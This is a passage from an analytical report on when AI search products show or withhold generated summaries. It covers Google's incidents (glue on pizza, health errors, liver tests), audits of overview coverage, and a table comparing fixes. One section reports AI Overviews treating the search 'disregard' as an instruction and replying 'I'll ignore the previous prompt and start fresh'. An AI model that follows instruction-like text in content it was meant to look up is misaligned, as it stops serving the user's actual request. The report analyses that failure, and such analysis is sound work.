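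In a June 2024 help page, Google told people that they might see AI Overviews on more searches if they joined an experiment in Search Labs, its testing program. Google was therefore prepared to run more than one setting for when to show an overview at the same time. Which searches showed one was partly a product decision, and did not depend only on what the model could answer well.

People still can't turn AI Overviews off. Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search*, describes two workarounds. Adding "-ai" to a query removes the overview, but it also makes Google filter out the term "AI", so it fails for searches about AI. The Web filter shows only text links, and Chrome users can make it their default. When Corbett did so, he lost the top news stories, the information cards and the use of the search bar as a calculator. The Web filter therefore offers less than the page Google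 shows when it withholds a summary itself, which keeps these features.

### AI Mode's fallback to links

In the March 2025 document, Google described AI Mode as an opt-in experiment for "power users" who wanted AI responses to more of their searches. Google expected AI Mode to answer "far more queries" than AI Overviews because AI Mode used more advanced models.

Google said AI Mode would show links instead of an AI-generated answer in two situations. When its systems detect that a person may be in a vulnerable situation, such as self-harm, or is looking for explicit content, AI Mode aims to show links and existing search features where appropriate. It would also show links when there isn't high confidence in the helpfulness and quality of the response, which Google thought more likely for current events.

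The confidence rule for AI Mode is clearer than the one for AI Overviews because it refers to a particular response and specifies what the user gets instead. However, Google described the rule as caution for "this early testing phase". Search Engine Journal reported that Google has since rolled out AI Mode across Search, and Google doesn't commit in the document to keeping the rule.

Answering more queries need not mean accepting more errors. People who open AI Mode have asked for a written answer, so it makes sense to worry less about whether the answer adds to the links. Their request is a good reason to answer more low-stakes queries, but, like poor links, it lowers the threshold for answering much less when an error could do serious harm.

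This defense is weaker if people enter AI Mode without choosing to. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reported that the AI Overviews that Google began opening in full in August include an "Ask anything" box that leads to AI Mode. Previously, users saw the box only after clicking "Show more". Google had not announced the change, and the co-founder of a search marketing agency pointed it out. Someone who types a follow-up question into the box moves from a product with a narrow trigger to one with a broad trigger, perhaps without noticing.

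AI Mode's links can also differ from the ordinary results for the same query, because AI Mode may carry over context from earlier questions. Someone who asks about a lake's north beach and then about the whole lake could get links that still favor the north beach.

Google says it trains AI Mode's model by rewarding statements that are more likely to be accurate and that its sources support. Google doesn't say whether it also rewards the model for declining to answer. If it doesn't, the incentive to guess, which Kalai and colleagues describe, could remain.

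### The precedent of featured snippets

Before AI Overviews, Google already had to decide when to show featured snippets, the passages it copies from web pages. According to its help page, Google shows a snippet when its systems determine that the format will help people find what they want. Its rule for AI Overviews is similar.

In August 2022 Google described a change to how it handles searches based on a false premise. A search for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" had produced a snippet with the correct date of Lincoln's assassination, but the snippet seemed to accept that a cartoon dog was the killer. Google trained its systems to detect false premises better, and announced that it had reduced the triggering of snippets "in these cases by 40%". Search Engine Roundtable reported the same figure, but it was quoting Google, so Google is the only source for it.

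The 40% is a relative reduction, and Google did not publish the starting rate. A drop from 500 snippets per 1,000 false-premise searches to 300 would be a 40% reduction, and so would a drop from 50 to 30. Google also did not say how many ordinary questions lost a useful snippet because the system wrongly suspected a false premise. In the experiments on premise detectors, such mistakes could outnumber the false premises caught.

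As an alternative to withholding a snippet, Google removed the false part and kept the accurate information, according to Search Engine Roundtable. This would help someone who is mistaken about who killed Lincoln more than an unexplained list of links would.

The same update included a consensus check. Some snippets have a callout, a short answer in larger type, such as "8 and ⅓ minutes" for the time light takes to travel from the Sun to Earth. Google's software began comparing callouts with other high-quality sources, even those that used different words. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, told Search Engine Roundtable that the check would be hard to manipulate because snippets come from the top results, which are generally not low quality. The argument is sound for popular subjects, but in a data void the top results may all be bad.

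In that update, Google also introduced the low-quality banner that Robertson and colleagues could no longer find by September 2024. It said "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search" and gave advice such as checking the source. The banner is similar to the notice that the AI Overviews policy lacks.

### Guessing what kind of answer people want

Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser and search engine, decides whether to show an answer automatically based on the purpose of the query. In 2024 it announced that it would by default answer questions that were likely informational, such as "How do I find north when hiking?" Users who were looking for a particular website, researching a purchase or trying to complete a task could instead click a button to request an answer.

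Josep Pujol, Brave's head of search, used more than a year of data from an earlier version to estimate that between a quarter and a third of queries suit a written answer. The rest include searches like "Bank of America login". MediaPost's *Brave Browser Adds Detailed Answers Without Switching Modes* reported more than 15 million answers a day, and Search Engine Journal reported Brave's claim of about 1.5 billion queries a month, or 50 million a day. These later figures imply that Brave answers about 30% of queries, which is consistent with Pujol's estimate.

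Pujol argues that automatic answers are convenient because people search to finish some other task and don't want to work out which tool suits each query. But Pujol also called triggering, or deciding when to show an answer, "one of the most challenging tasks". Knowing the purpose of a query doesn't help a search engine judge the evidence. For example, "Is it safe to swim in Lake Orrin today" is a question whether or not the county has tested the water.

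Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, another privacy-focused search engine, explains in *9 ways DuckDuckGo's Search Assist Differs from Google's AI Overviews* that when the company doesn't think an answer is better than the other results, it puts the answer in the middle or at the bottom of the page, or leaves it out. This is the same comparison as in the search rule. The lower positions give the company an option between showing an answer prominently and withholding it. A person who reaches an answer halfway down the page has already passed several links, so a mistake there should mislead fewer people.

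DuckDuckGo also uses an answer's position on the page to introduce new languages. In the company's podcast *Duck Tales* (2026), product manager Ewa Sobula said that Italian answers would start further down the page until the team was confident enough to move them to the top. She said that roughly a quarter of searches get an answer. Staff judge large sets of answers by hand and retest them over time, which is better evidence than a model's rating of its own answers. Sobula called the share of incorrect answers "really low" but did not give a number.

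DuckDuckGo keeps its first answer to about two sentences to limit errors. Weinberg adds that the answer usually draws on only two sources, because a lot of overlapping information can confuse models. But with only two sources, the system has little chance of detecting a disagreement.

### Letting people choose

DuckDuckGo users can also choose whether answers appear "often", "sometimes" (the default), "on-demand" or "never", according to the company's help page. "Sometimes" shows an answer only when it is highly relevant, according to Digital Trends, and "on-demand" shows one only after the user clicks. While promoting the feature, DuckDuckGo said that people who chose "often" should see answers over 20% of the time, which suggests that even on that setting most searches would show none. DuckDuckGo also runs a separate web address with all AI features turned off.

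The company's reason is that "not everyone wants AI in their lives". A setting works well for differences in taste, because a search engine that doesn't track people has few other ways to learn how much each of them values a summary. But it handles risk poorly, since the same setting applies to searches about film times and drug doses. The help page doesn't explain whether the "often" setting shows answers that are less useful or less certain, and only less certain answers would expose people to a higher error rate.

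Kagi, a paid search engine, leaves the decision almost entirely to its users. According to Kagi's *Quick Answer*, they can request a summary by clicking a button, pressing the "q" key, or ending the query with a question mark, and they can switch off the question-mark rule. Users can predict this trigger, unlike any confidence score, but it doesn't depend on the quality of the evidence. For example, adding a question mark to the Lake Orrin query changes the result from links to a summary.

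When Kagi introduced summaries in March 2023, it argued that AI should be optional and that search should work well without it. It compared a good tool to an autopilot that the pilot can override at any time. It also claimed that language models could not indicate when they had low confidence. That claim was too strong, because confidence scores caught some errors in the experiments, but the scores are unreliable enough that asking the user first is still reasonable.

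Kagi supported its case with a test of 56 deliberately difficult questions. Its own system answered 43 correctly, or 77%, and the best competitor answered 44. Both scored just below the 80% threshold for automatically answering low-stakes questions with good links. The results are old and come only from difficult questions, so they aren't enough to decide what Kagi should do now.

Showing a summary only when someone asks for it avoids interrupting people who want a website, and it saves the search company the cost of generating summaries that nobody reads. But the people who would benefit most from a summary may never notice the button for requesting one.

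### Products that answer by default

Bing has a separate product for people who want written answers. Microsoft's *Copilot Search in Bing* tells users to click an icon to open it. The main decision there is what form the response should take. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Releases Copilot Search in Bing*, it may be a clear answer, a summary of the main points or a layout of information, depending on the query.

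Microsoft is less clear about when generated text appears on Bing's ordinary results page. Its comparison of Bing with Copilot Search lists "AI-generated responses" under both, but "a concise answer" only under Copilot Search, and it gives no rule for the ordinary page. In a separate note, Microsoft describes classifiers that detect harmful content in users' messages and in the system's output, but the note is about the Copilot chatbot.

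Ask Brave, which Brave launched in 2025, also answers by default once a person opens it. Users can open it by clicking a button or tab, adding two question marks to a query, or making it their homepage. Brave says Ask Brave adjusts the level of detail to the query and always bases its answers on web results.

This design makes the most sense for complicated questions that need several follow-ups, since a person doing that kind of research would find it tiresome if answers appeared for some queries and not others. It makes less sense for someone who sets Ask Brave as their homepage, because they choose once, probably with easy questions in mind, and the choice then applies to every later query, including the rare dangerous one.

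### Testing what companies say

Statements about controls are the easiest to check, because anyone can open the settings and try them. Brave's AI search features are all optional, according to PPC Land, but Brave shows some answers by default, so "optional" here means that people can turn them off. In the forum thread *How to remove AI (in brave search)*, a user complained that the default settings came back after a single search. One complaint doesn't establish a general fault, and a browser that deletes its cookies could cause the same problem.

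Rules that use phrases like "designed to" and "may not" are much harder to test. Screenshots of AI Overviews on breaking stories do not contradict Google's policy, however many there are. An auditor could, however, check a promise to block at least 95% of summaries on a published set of test queries.

Claims about accuracy need a definition and a rate. In its EU report, Google says that tying AI Overviews closely to web pages makes hallucinations "very rare", but it gives no figure. That statement and the rate Petrova described, one unsupported claim in nine, could both be true if Google is using a narrower definition, such as claims invented from nothing. Admissions are more credible than boasts because companies have little reason to invent them, so Pujol's remark about the difficulty of triggering is useful evidence.

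A search company's silence about its rules for showing summaries is little evidence of whether it has any. Microsoft may have detailed internal rules for Bing, and Google may have a different threshold for every medical topic. Regulators see more than the public does. Ferrari (2025), in *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*, reported that Google gave the European Commission a separate risk assessment of AI Overviews before their EU launch. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, complained that the details were "mysterious".

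The Digital Services Act now lets non-commercial researchers apply to national regulators for internal company data on risks to society. AlgorithmWatch applied in the first week, asking how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google to read the AI Overview. Researchers could similarly ask how many queries each of Google's checks blocks and how often human reviewers agree with the decision.

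## Incidents that led companies to withdraw summaries

Outsiders learn most about the checks from public failures, and will until companies release figures like these. Google's failures are the best documented, and the company has withdrawn summaries in response to several of them.

### Rocks and glue, May 2024

Soon after AI Overviews reached all US users, someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza". Digital Trends (2024) reported that the overview suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into the sauce. The advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Google's software picked a bad source rather than hitting a data void, since the query was sensible and the web has plenty of good advice about pizza. The joke directly addressed the question, so it would pass a relevance check, and a draft that repeated it would match its source.

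The other famous query, "How many rocks should I eat?", did fall into a data void. According to Google, practically nobody had searched for it before the screenshots spread, and few pages treated the question seriously. One page that addressed it was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. The overview repeated the satire and linked to that site. A false-premise detector might have stopped this query, which assumes that people should eat some rocks, but it would not have stopped the pizza query, which has no false premise.

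Google reported a large number of faked screenshots. Some seemed to show AI Overviews giving dangerous advice about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars, but Google says those overviews never appeared. A screenshot alone is therefore weak evidence that an incident happened.

Google apparently deleted the offending answers by hand at first, according to heise online's *Too much glue on the pizza and gasoline in the spaghetti*, which cited The Verge. On 31 May it announced "more than a dozen technical improvements", as O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*. Some of these limited the model's use of satire and humor, and of ordinary users' posts where those could lead to misleading advice. Others changed when overviews appear. Google built better detection of nonsensical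 queries that shouldn't get an overview, restricted queries on which overviews "were not proving to be as helpful", and refined the trigger for health queries. It gave no figures for how well the changes worked.

In the short term, AI Overviews disappeared from many more searches than those about rocks and glue. A writer for Lifehacker tried about two dozen ordinary searches, such as "how to make banana pudding", of a kind that AI Overviews had previously answered without error. None produced an overview. If each search had a 20% chance of producing one, the chance of seeing none in 24 tries would be about 0.5%, so the result is unlikely to be bad luck. Users evidently lost some good, low-risk answers.

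The Platformer article *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the rock advice no longer appeared, and argued that Google could have limited the launch of AI Overviews to a few narrow categories. Starting with a list of permitted topics would have avoided many of these errors, but it would also have delayed useful answers on other topics.

### How the glue advice came back

According to 9to5Google, Google stopped showing overviews on the queries that had produced the advice to add glue to pizza. The withdrawal lasted only a few weeks. In June 2024 Colin McMillen, a software developer, noticed that "how much glue to add to pizza" still produced an overview with the same advice, now citing news articles about the original mistake.

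The new query was harder in one respect, because it assumes that glue belongs on pizza. Articles mocking the advice also had to repeat it, so they matched the query closely. Limits on satire and forum posts did not help because the new sources were news sites, which are usually reliable. Fortune (2024) compared the result to a feedback loop, in which more coverage of the error gives the software more material to repeat it from.

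Fortune's reporters tried various searches about pizza, cheese and glue and saw no overview, so Google may have blocked more wordings by then. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) noted that Google had already cut how often overviews appeared. Once an error becomes famous, it is hard to test whether the company has fixed it. A good result on the original query could come from a better detector, a block on that query or the hundreds of pages about the error that are now on the web.

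The restriction on nonsense queries has not fully held either. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, entered a made-up query in October. Google returned an overview saying that the message "might have been a typo or random keyboard input" and offering to help with something else. Schwartz thinks Google has done this for a while. The reply is harmless and makes no false claim. It may even mean that the detector worked and that Google now prefers a notice to an empty space. But an outside auditor who counts overviews would record this query as answered, even though Google declined to answer it.

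### One violation in 7 million queries

In May 2024, Google reported that it had found a content-policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. Google defines these violations as information that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", which could include advice to eat rocks but not the wrong opening date for a bridge. The violation rate could therefore be this low even if one in ten AI Overviews contained a false statement.

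Google also counted unique queries, so if a million people saw the same harmful answer to the same query, it counted once.

Google says it "found" these violations, and mentions monitoring feedback and external reports. By the arithmetic in the theory section, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 7 million would take about 21 million checks with no violations. Google is unlikely to have had people read that many overviews, so the figure probably depends on automated filters, complaints or both. If so, it leaves out violations that neither caught.

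### What health charities found in 2025

In 2024, Google described its guardrails for health as already strong. In March 2025, 70 British health organizations, including charities and parts of the National Health Service (NHS), met online to discuss AI summaries. The Patient Information Forum's resulting report, *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, collects errors that specialist charities found in their own fields.

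In the most alarming example, an overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Pancreatic Cancer UK called this the exact opposite of what is recommended, because many patients need those foods to gain or maintain weight. A patient who followed the overview might become too underweight for treatment. The report doesn't identify the cause, but the software may have applied general healthy-eating advice to people who need the reverse.

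Other errors came from small changes in wording. An overview gave the length of manic episodes as a week, which is only the minimum for a diagnosis. The mental health charity Mind warned that this could put people off seeking help. The MS Society found an overview that treated secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as a stage after primary progressive disease, but they are separate diagnoses with different treatments. The charity suspected that the software had inferred an order from the words "primary" and "secondary".

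The Lullaby Trust, a charity that advises on safe sleep for babies, found a Google AI Overview claiming that it had worked with a company on a baby bed. The charity had never worked with the company, which sells products that conflict with its advice, and it could find no source for the claim online. If the charity's search was thorough, the model invented the partnership. Google says AI Overviews generally don't make things up.

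Mind also tried "I'm being spied on", a search that someone with psychosis might make. The overview focused on identifying the spy and taking the threat seriously, which could reinforce a delusion. The same advice could be useful to a person with a violent former partner. The query contains no medical term, so a filter that blocks mental health topics could easily miss it. Blocking the query itself would take help away from people who really are under surveillance. A better response might cover both possibilities and give sources of support for each.

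The MS Society published a web page that answered the exact question Google's overview had got wrong, and the overview then gave the right answer without any action by Google. People who fill data voids with falsehoods use the same method. The charity had noticed the error only by chance, and the report argues that charities don't have the resources to keep finding and correcting mistakes this way.

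The organizations asked Google to suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK until it had resolved the problems with accuracy and safety. They have some interest in the matter, since half of those at the meeting reported a fall in traffic to their websites. This is a reason for caution about their general conclusions, but it has little bearing on specific medical questions, such as whether people with pancreatic cancer should eat fat. According to the Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*, the coalition presented the report to Google in July 2025.

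### Liver blood tests, January 2026

One example in that report was the query "What is the normal range for liver blood tests". The British Liver Trust objected that the ranges in the overview were accurate only for adult men and ignored wide differences by sex, ethnicity and age. Three of the sources were American and one was Indian. The charity warned that because those countries use different standards, the figures could differ from what British doctors consider normal by up to a factor of ten.

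The overview also didn't mention that some people with serious liver disease get normal results. These people might skip a follow-up appointment if an overview reassured them. Conversely, the charity says that 20% of people with results outside the normal range have a completely healthy liver.

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of misleading health overviews, including this one. Later that month the newspaper reported that Google had removed the overviews for the charity's exact question and for the same question with "function" in place of "blood". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) checked both queries two days after that report and found short excerpts from ordinary search results instead of an overview. An excerpt can contain the same bare numbers, so the benefit of withdrawing the overview depended on which pages replaced it.

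The block was narrow. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reported that searches for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced overviews. (LFT stands for liver function test.) Google said it was reviewing these new examples. Patients might well copy the abbreviation from a sheet of results, so the people with most reason to search could still have seen an overview. So could anyone who typed the full question, saw no overview and tried a shorter version.

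Google would not comment on individual removals. It said its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. It also said that it makes broad improvements when overviews miss context and takes action under its policies where appropriate.

Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removal but also objected to how the overviews had presented the numbers. A liver function test is a collection of different tests, and Hebditch said the bold list in the overviews made it easy to miss that the figures might be for the wrong test. The overviews also gave no warning that a person with serious disease can have normal results.

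Google and Hebditch could both be right about the facts. Each number might match a reputable page, and the draft would then pass the claim-by-claim checks described earlier. But those checks test only what a summary contains, and the main danger here was what it left out. For this kind of query, Google could require every overview to state that ranges vary and that a normal result does not rule out disease, and show links instead if the model could not include both warnings. On the charity's evidence, that would be a better remedy than blocking two sentences.

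On 29 January the British Liver Trust (2026) reported that Google had "adjusted" its summaries on liver tests. The Trust called this an important first step but warned that a differently worded question might produce a misleading overview.

### Uneven withholding on presidents' health

Withholding a summary can also cause an incident. In autumn 2025, The Verge reported that Google appeared to treat searches about Donald Trump's mental health differently from searches about Joe Biden's. Lubin tested this for The Independent in *Google AI Overview appears to block results*. The query "is trump in cognitive decline" brought up the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search", while the same query about Biden produced a summary. In AI Mode, the Trump query returned a list of ten news reports, while the Biden query returned a written answer.

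Other tests gave different results. When Lubin tried The Verge's query, "does trump show signs of dementia", the message no longer appeared. MobileSyrup's *Google potentially hiding AI Overview searches about Trump's mental state* reported getting no overview for any question about either president, but getting one for a question about Justin Trudeau and Katy Perry. Google told Lubin that its systems decide automatically when an AI response will be useful and that the outcome is "not always 100 percent consistent". It also mentioned that AI Mode falls back to links for current events.

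A rule about current events could produce this difference without any political motive, because news about a sitting president is more likely to count as current. Chance could also produce it. If each query had an independent 50% chance of getting a summary, a pair of searches would show Biden's summary and withhold Trump's a quarter of the time. These reports cannot rule out a deliberate block either. An auditor would need to run many matched queries about both men, repeat them over several days and compare the rates. Withholding both summaries would have been easy to defend, since neither question has a reliable answer without a medical examination.

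Google's published policy doesn't promise to tell people when it has withheld an overview. In this case Google did tell them, but it gave no reason, and the bare notice made readers suspicious. Google could have explained itself in only a few more words, such as "This topic is changing quickly, so here are news reports."

### Searches mistaken for commands, May 2026

On 22 May 2026, Google's AI Overviews treated searches for the word "disregard" as an instruction and replied, "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh." Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reproduced the problem with "remember", "start", "finished", "ignore" and "forget". Adding "definition" to the query did not always help, according to 9to5Google's *Google's AI Overviews break the dictionary when you use words like 'disregard'*.

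The web has excellent evidence for the meaning of "disregard", and the query contains no false premise. The failure occurred because the search engine passed the user's words to a model that follows instructions, without making clear enough that they were something to look up. Checks on the evidence would not have caught this, but a check on the draft could have, because the reply had nothing to do with any dictionary page.

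Results also varied between searches. Engadget staff reproduced the odd replies, but one search in a private browser window brought up the usual definition (Engadget, *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore*, 2026).

Google told MacRumors that the bug was unrelated to the larger search redesign it had recently announced. It said AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix would follow soon (*Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google [Updated]* (2026)). The Logical Indian reports that Google began disabling overviews for words like "disregard" the same afternoon, and that people who searched for the word then saw news stories about the bug.

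For this query, a correct overview added little, because Google already had a dictionary box that gave the definition in a fixed format. Even a small chance of error was therefore a reason to keep the box, but overviews had largely taken over its role. Google did not learn that lesson from the incident, since by November it was opening overviews in full for all definition searches.

### Blocking a query, a topic or a type of failure

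Google said in 2024 that it doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one", but the later incidents suggest that it sometimes does, at least as a first step. Two questions about liver tests lost their overviews, while an abbreviated version of the same question kept one. Google most likely blocked those two exact questions. Alternatively, all the versions may have had confidence scores close to the threshold, and a small change to the system affected some of them.

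An invented example shows how much the type of fix matters. Suppose people make 10,000 searches for the normal ranges of blood tests. Every summary is misleading for the 1,000 searches about liver tests, as are 5% of the summaries for the other 9,000. Two exact wordings account for 300 of the liver searches. The company could block those two wordings, all liver tests or all blood-test ranges, or it could build a detector that catches 80% of the misleading summaries and wrongly blocks 10% of the good ones. A good summary is worth 1 unit and links alone are worth 0.6. The last two columns give the total value if a misleading summary does 4 or 50 units of harm.

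| Response | Misleading summaries shown | Good summaries lost | Value (harm of 4) | Value (harm of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,450 | 0 | 2,750 | −63,950 |
| Block two wordings | 1,150 | 0 | 4,130 | −48,770 |
| Block liver tests | 450 | 0 | 7,350 | −13,350 |
| Block all blood-test ranges | 0 | 8,550 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Detector | 290 | 855 | 7,744 | −5,596 |

Blocking summaries for the two wordings leaves most of the misleading summaries in place. It is still worth doing because an engineer can do it within hours, and users lose nothing useful when every summary for those queries is bad. It is a poor final fix because someone has to discover each new wording, and that person is often a patient.

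When the harm is moderate, blocking summaries about liver tests works almost as well as the detector, and the company can do it much sooner. But the company must know where the errors are. In the example they are concentrated in one narrow subject, while the charities' real cases ranged from infant sleep to migraine.

When the harm is severe, only the block on all blood-test ranges leaves users better off than having neither summaries nor links. The detector would have to catch about 96% of the misleading summaries to do as well as this block, compared with 54% when the harm is moderate. Few of the detectors in the experiments come close to 96% without blocking a large share of good answers. The charities' request to suspend health summaries therefore makes sense for the most dangerous subjects, but suspending them for all health subjects would also remove the most helpful ones, such as a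 correct list of heart attack symptoms.

A topic block also needs a classifier that recognizes the topic, and many would fail to recognize it in "I'm being spied on." If a topic's boundary depends on whether something is in the news, similar questions about two people can get different treatment, as with the two presidents, and the company will have to explain why.

Only a better detector can handle wordings and subjects that nobody has reported, but it takes longer to build, and outsiders can hardly tell whether it works. The sensible order is to block the reported wordings at once, block the surrounding subject while engineers look for the cause, and lift the subject block when the new detector passes a test on new wordings. For searches about liver tests, those wordings should have included the abbreviations that patients use.

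Even a recent test needs to be repeated, because the overview can change from one search to the next. The Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries* describes a cancer charity's search for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests". The overview listed a Pap test, which screens for early changes in the cervix and does not detect vaginal cancer. When the charity repeated the search, the text and the sources changed. If an error appears in 20% of the overviews generated for a query, someone who checks once has an 80% chance of missing it. It takes 14 checks to bring that chance below 5%.

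### Why incidents don't reveal the error rate

An error becomes an incident only if someone notices it, shares it and gets attention. The advice to put glue on pizza easily met all three conditions. The liver test ranges looked plausible, and only a specialist charity objected. Google disabled the "disregard" overviews within hours, but removed the liver overviews about six months after the charities' report was presented. Although this may be partly because anyone could see that the "disregard" reply was wrong, whereas Google disputed many of the medical errors, the speed of these withdrawals still corresponded more closely to publicity than to harm.

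Surveys of whether people have seen errors also don't show how often errors occur. The British Liver Trust cites one in which 49% of the Patient Information Forum's members had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their subject in AI Overviews. An error rate of about 1.3% would produce that result if each member had looked at 50 overviews, but the rate would have to be about 13% if each had looked at only five. To estimate the rate, researchers have to choose queries before they know the answers and check all the summaries that appear, as the audit *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) set out to do with the claims it collected.

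A fall in the number of incidents doesn't show that summaries have become more accurate. After May 2024 Google showed fewer overviews, which would have reduced the number of viral mistakes even if the remaining overviews were just as likely to be wrong. Journalists may also lose interest in absurd answers after covering several similar ones.

Incidents are an especially poor way to find summaries that a company should have shown, because someone who would have benefited from a correct overview just sees a page of links and has no reason to complain. The Trump searches drew attention because the omission looked political, and the Lifehacker writer noticed the missing summary for banana pudding only while writing about AI Overviews. A company that adjusted its trigger only in response to incidents would hear mostly about strange answers and rarely learn that it had withheld a good one.

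## Outside measurements of which queries receive a summary

Since late 2024, outside audits have found AI Overviews on anywhere from 8% to 97% of the queries they tested. These results mostly don't contradict each other, because the audits tested very different queries at different times, but none of them gives the share of all searches that get a summary today.

### How the audits worked

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring what ordinary people see. The Pew Research Center team recorded the web browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025. Participants made 68,879 distinct queries, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI overview. The team collected the result pages on 10 and 11 April, weeks after many of the searches, so any overviews that Google added or removed in the meantime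 would distort the count.

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran about 12,000 real queries from nine public collections on Google in seven countries in autumn 2024. They ran the same queries again about ten months later, so that any change in how many received a summary would come from Google. In the US, the share that received one rose from 42% to 67%. In October and November 2025 they ran the same queries in 236 more countries.

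For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 11,500 queries and ran it in December 2025. Overviews appeared for 65.6% of the queries. But the benchmark deliberately includes many shopping comparisons, debate topics and complicated questions, and the researchers consider the 51.5% rate on its 5,000 representative real-user queries a better guide. In a separate test of trending queries, overviews appeared for only 8.1%.

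For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected the trending US queries in 19 subject categories every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. They made 55,393 searches, each from a fresh browser with no history, and 7,583 of the result pages (13.7%) had an overview.

Three later audits are narrower. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (Zha and Chang, 2026) compared Google with Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, on 120 popular health queries. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two search engines on 500 general queries in English and Chinese. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) audited Google with 3,611 health questions from a test that doctors helped write.

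| Audit | Date of searches | Queries | Google coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | Oct–Nov 2024 | Mostly questions, US | 42% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | Everything the panel searched for, US | about 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | Aug–Sept 2025 | Same as in 2024, US | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Dec 2025 | Representative real-user queries | 51.5% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Dec 2025 | Trending queries | 8.1% |
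| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | March–April 2026 | Trending queries, US | 13.7% |
| Zha and Chang | May 2026 | Common health conditions | about 90% |
| Li and colleagues | June–July 2026 | General queries in English | 97.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Sept 2026 | Long health questions | 96.4% |

### Why the figures differ so much

Outside measurements differ mostly because their mixes of queries differ. In the seven countries that Aral and colleagues tested in both years, Google showed overviews in 2025 for 74% of questions, 45% of statements and 15% of navigational queries, where someone is looking for a particular website. Two-thirds of their queries were questions, so the overall rate was about 60%. If 10% of the queries had been questions, 40% statements and 50% navigational, the same software would have shown overviews for 33%.

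The same arithmetic explains much of the low figure for trending queries. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries, but only 7.6% of their searches were questions. If two-thirds had been questions, overviews would have appeared on about 46% of searches. In addition, half of their searches were about sport, and someone who types two team names probably wants the score.

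Questions get overviews more often than other queries partly because of their wording, but probably more because of what people want. Grossman and colleagues ran 1,000 questions both in full, such as "when was the first cell phone call made", and as keywords, such as "first cell phone call". The full questions got an overview 86.2% of the time and the keywords 76.5%, so wording alone added about 10 percentage points. The effect was much larger when the change in wording also changed the purpose of the search. Product searches such as "star lamp projector galaxy" got an overview 17.4% of the time, while questions based on those searches, such as which projector is best for a small room, got one 92% of the time. This fits the search rule in the theory section, since a written answer adds more to the links for someone who wants advice than for someone who wants to buy a lamp.

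Summaries appeared for 84.3% of the trending questions beginning with "how", 47.9% of those beginning with "who" and 39.8% of those beginning with "did". Xu and colleagues suggest that people who know less about a subject tend to ask full questions, and therefore see more generated text. This is plausible and would be a reason for particular care with questions, but their crawler submitted all the queries, so the audit provides no evidence about which people ask which kinds of query.

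Coverage has also grown quickly, rising by 25 percentage points in under a year for identical queries in the US. By summer 2026, Li and colleagues found overviews on 97.0% of English queries and 97.6% of the same queries in Chinese. Their queries came from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing searches that also supplied about 30% of the queries used by Aral and colleagues. A typical query is "how long to steam artichokes in steamer". Li and colleagues searched from Milan while signed in to a Google account, so the two audits are not strictly comparable, but these differences probably don't explain such a large increase.

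At 97% coverage, withholding summaries can improve accuracy only slightly. If 10% of a search engine's drafts are wrong and it withholds 3% of all drafts, even a perfect error detector can reduce the error rate only to about 7%. Google may prevent errors in other ways, such as rewriting drafts, but for this kind of query it no longer relies much on showing only links.

Even navigational queries may no longer be an exception. Southern (2026), in *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches*, reported in October that overviews appeared on most of the brand-name searches checked in a tracking exercise. The theory gives the least reason to show a summary for these searches. Big brands are a small and unusual sample, and Google has moved many of these overviews to the right-hand column, where they are less intrusive. Still, people make so many searches of this kind that covering them would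 raise overall coverage substantially.

None of the audits measured a representative sample of searches in late 2026. The Pew panel had the most realistic mix of queries, but its figure of 18% is more than a year and a half old and almost certainly too low. Counts of AI Overviews also leave out AI Mode. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports data from the analytics company Similarweb in which AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026. If AI Mode answered nearly all of those searches and half of the rest had an overview, about 53% of all searches would produce generated text.

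Coverage also varies by country. In late 2025, most countries with AI Overviews had coverage between 55% and 70% on the English queries that Aral and colleagues used. Iceland had 7.4% and Somalia 8.3%, while France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had none. The pages available to answer an English question are much the same in Iceland as in Switzerland, where coverage was over 55%. The gaps probably reflect legal or commercial decisions about where to launch rather than low confidence in the answers.

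Device and location within the US made little difference. Grossman and colleagues simulated mobile phones in New Jersey for their main test. When they repeated a sample on desktop computers in other places, coverage was 67.2% instead of 65.6%.

### How steady the decision is

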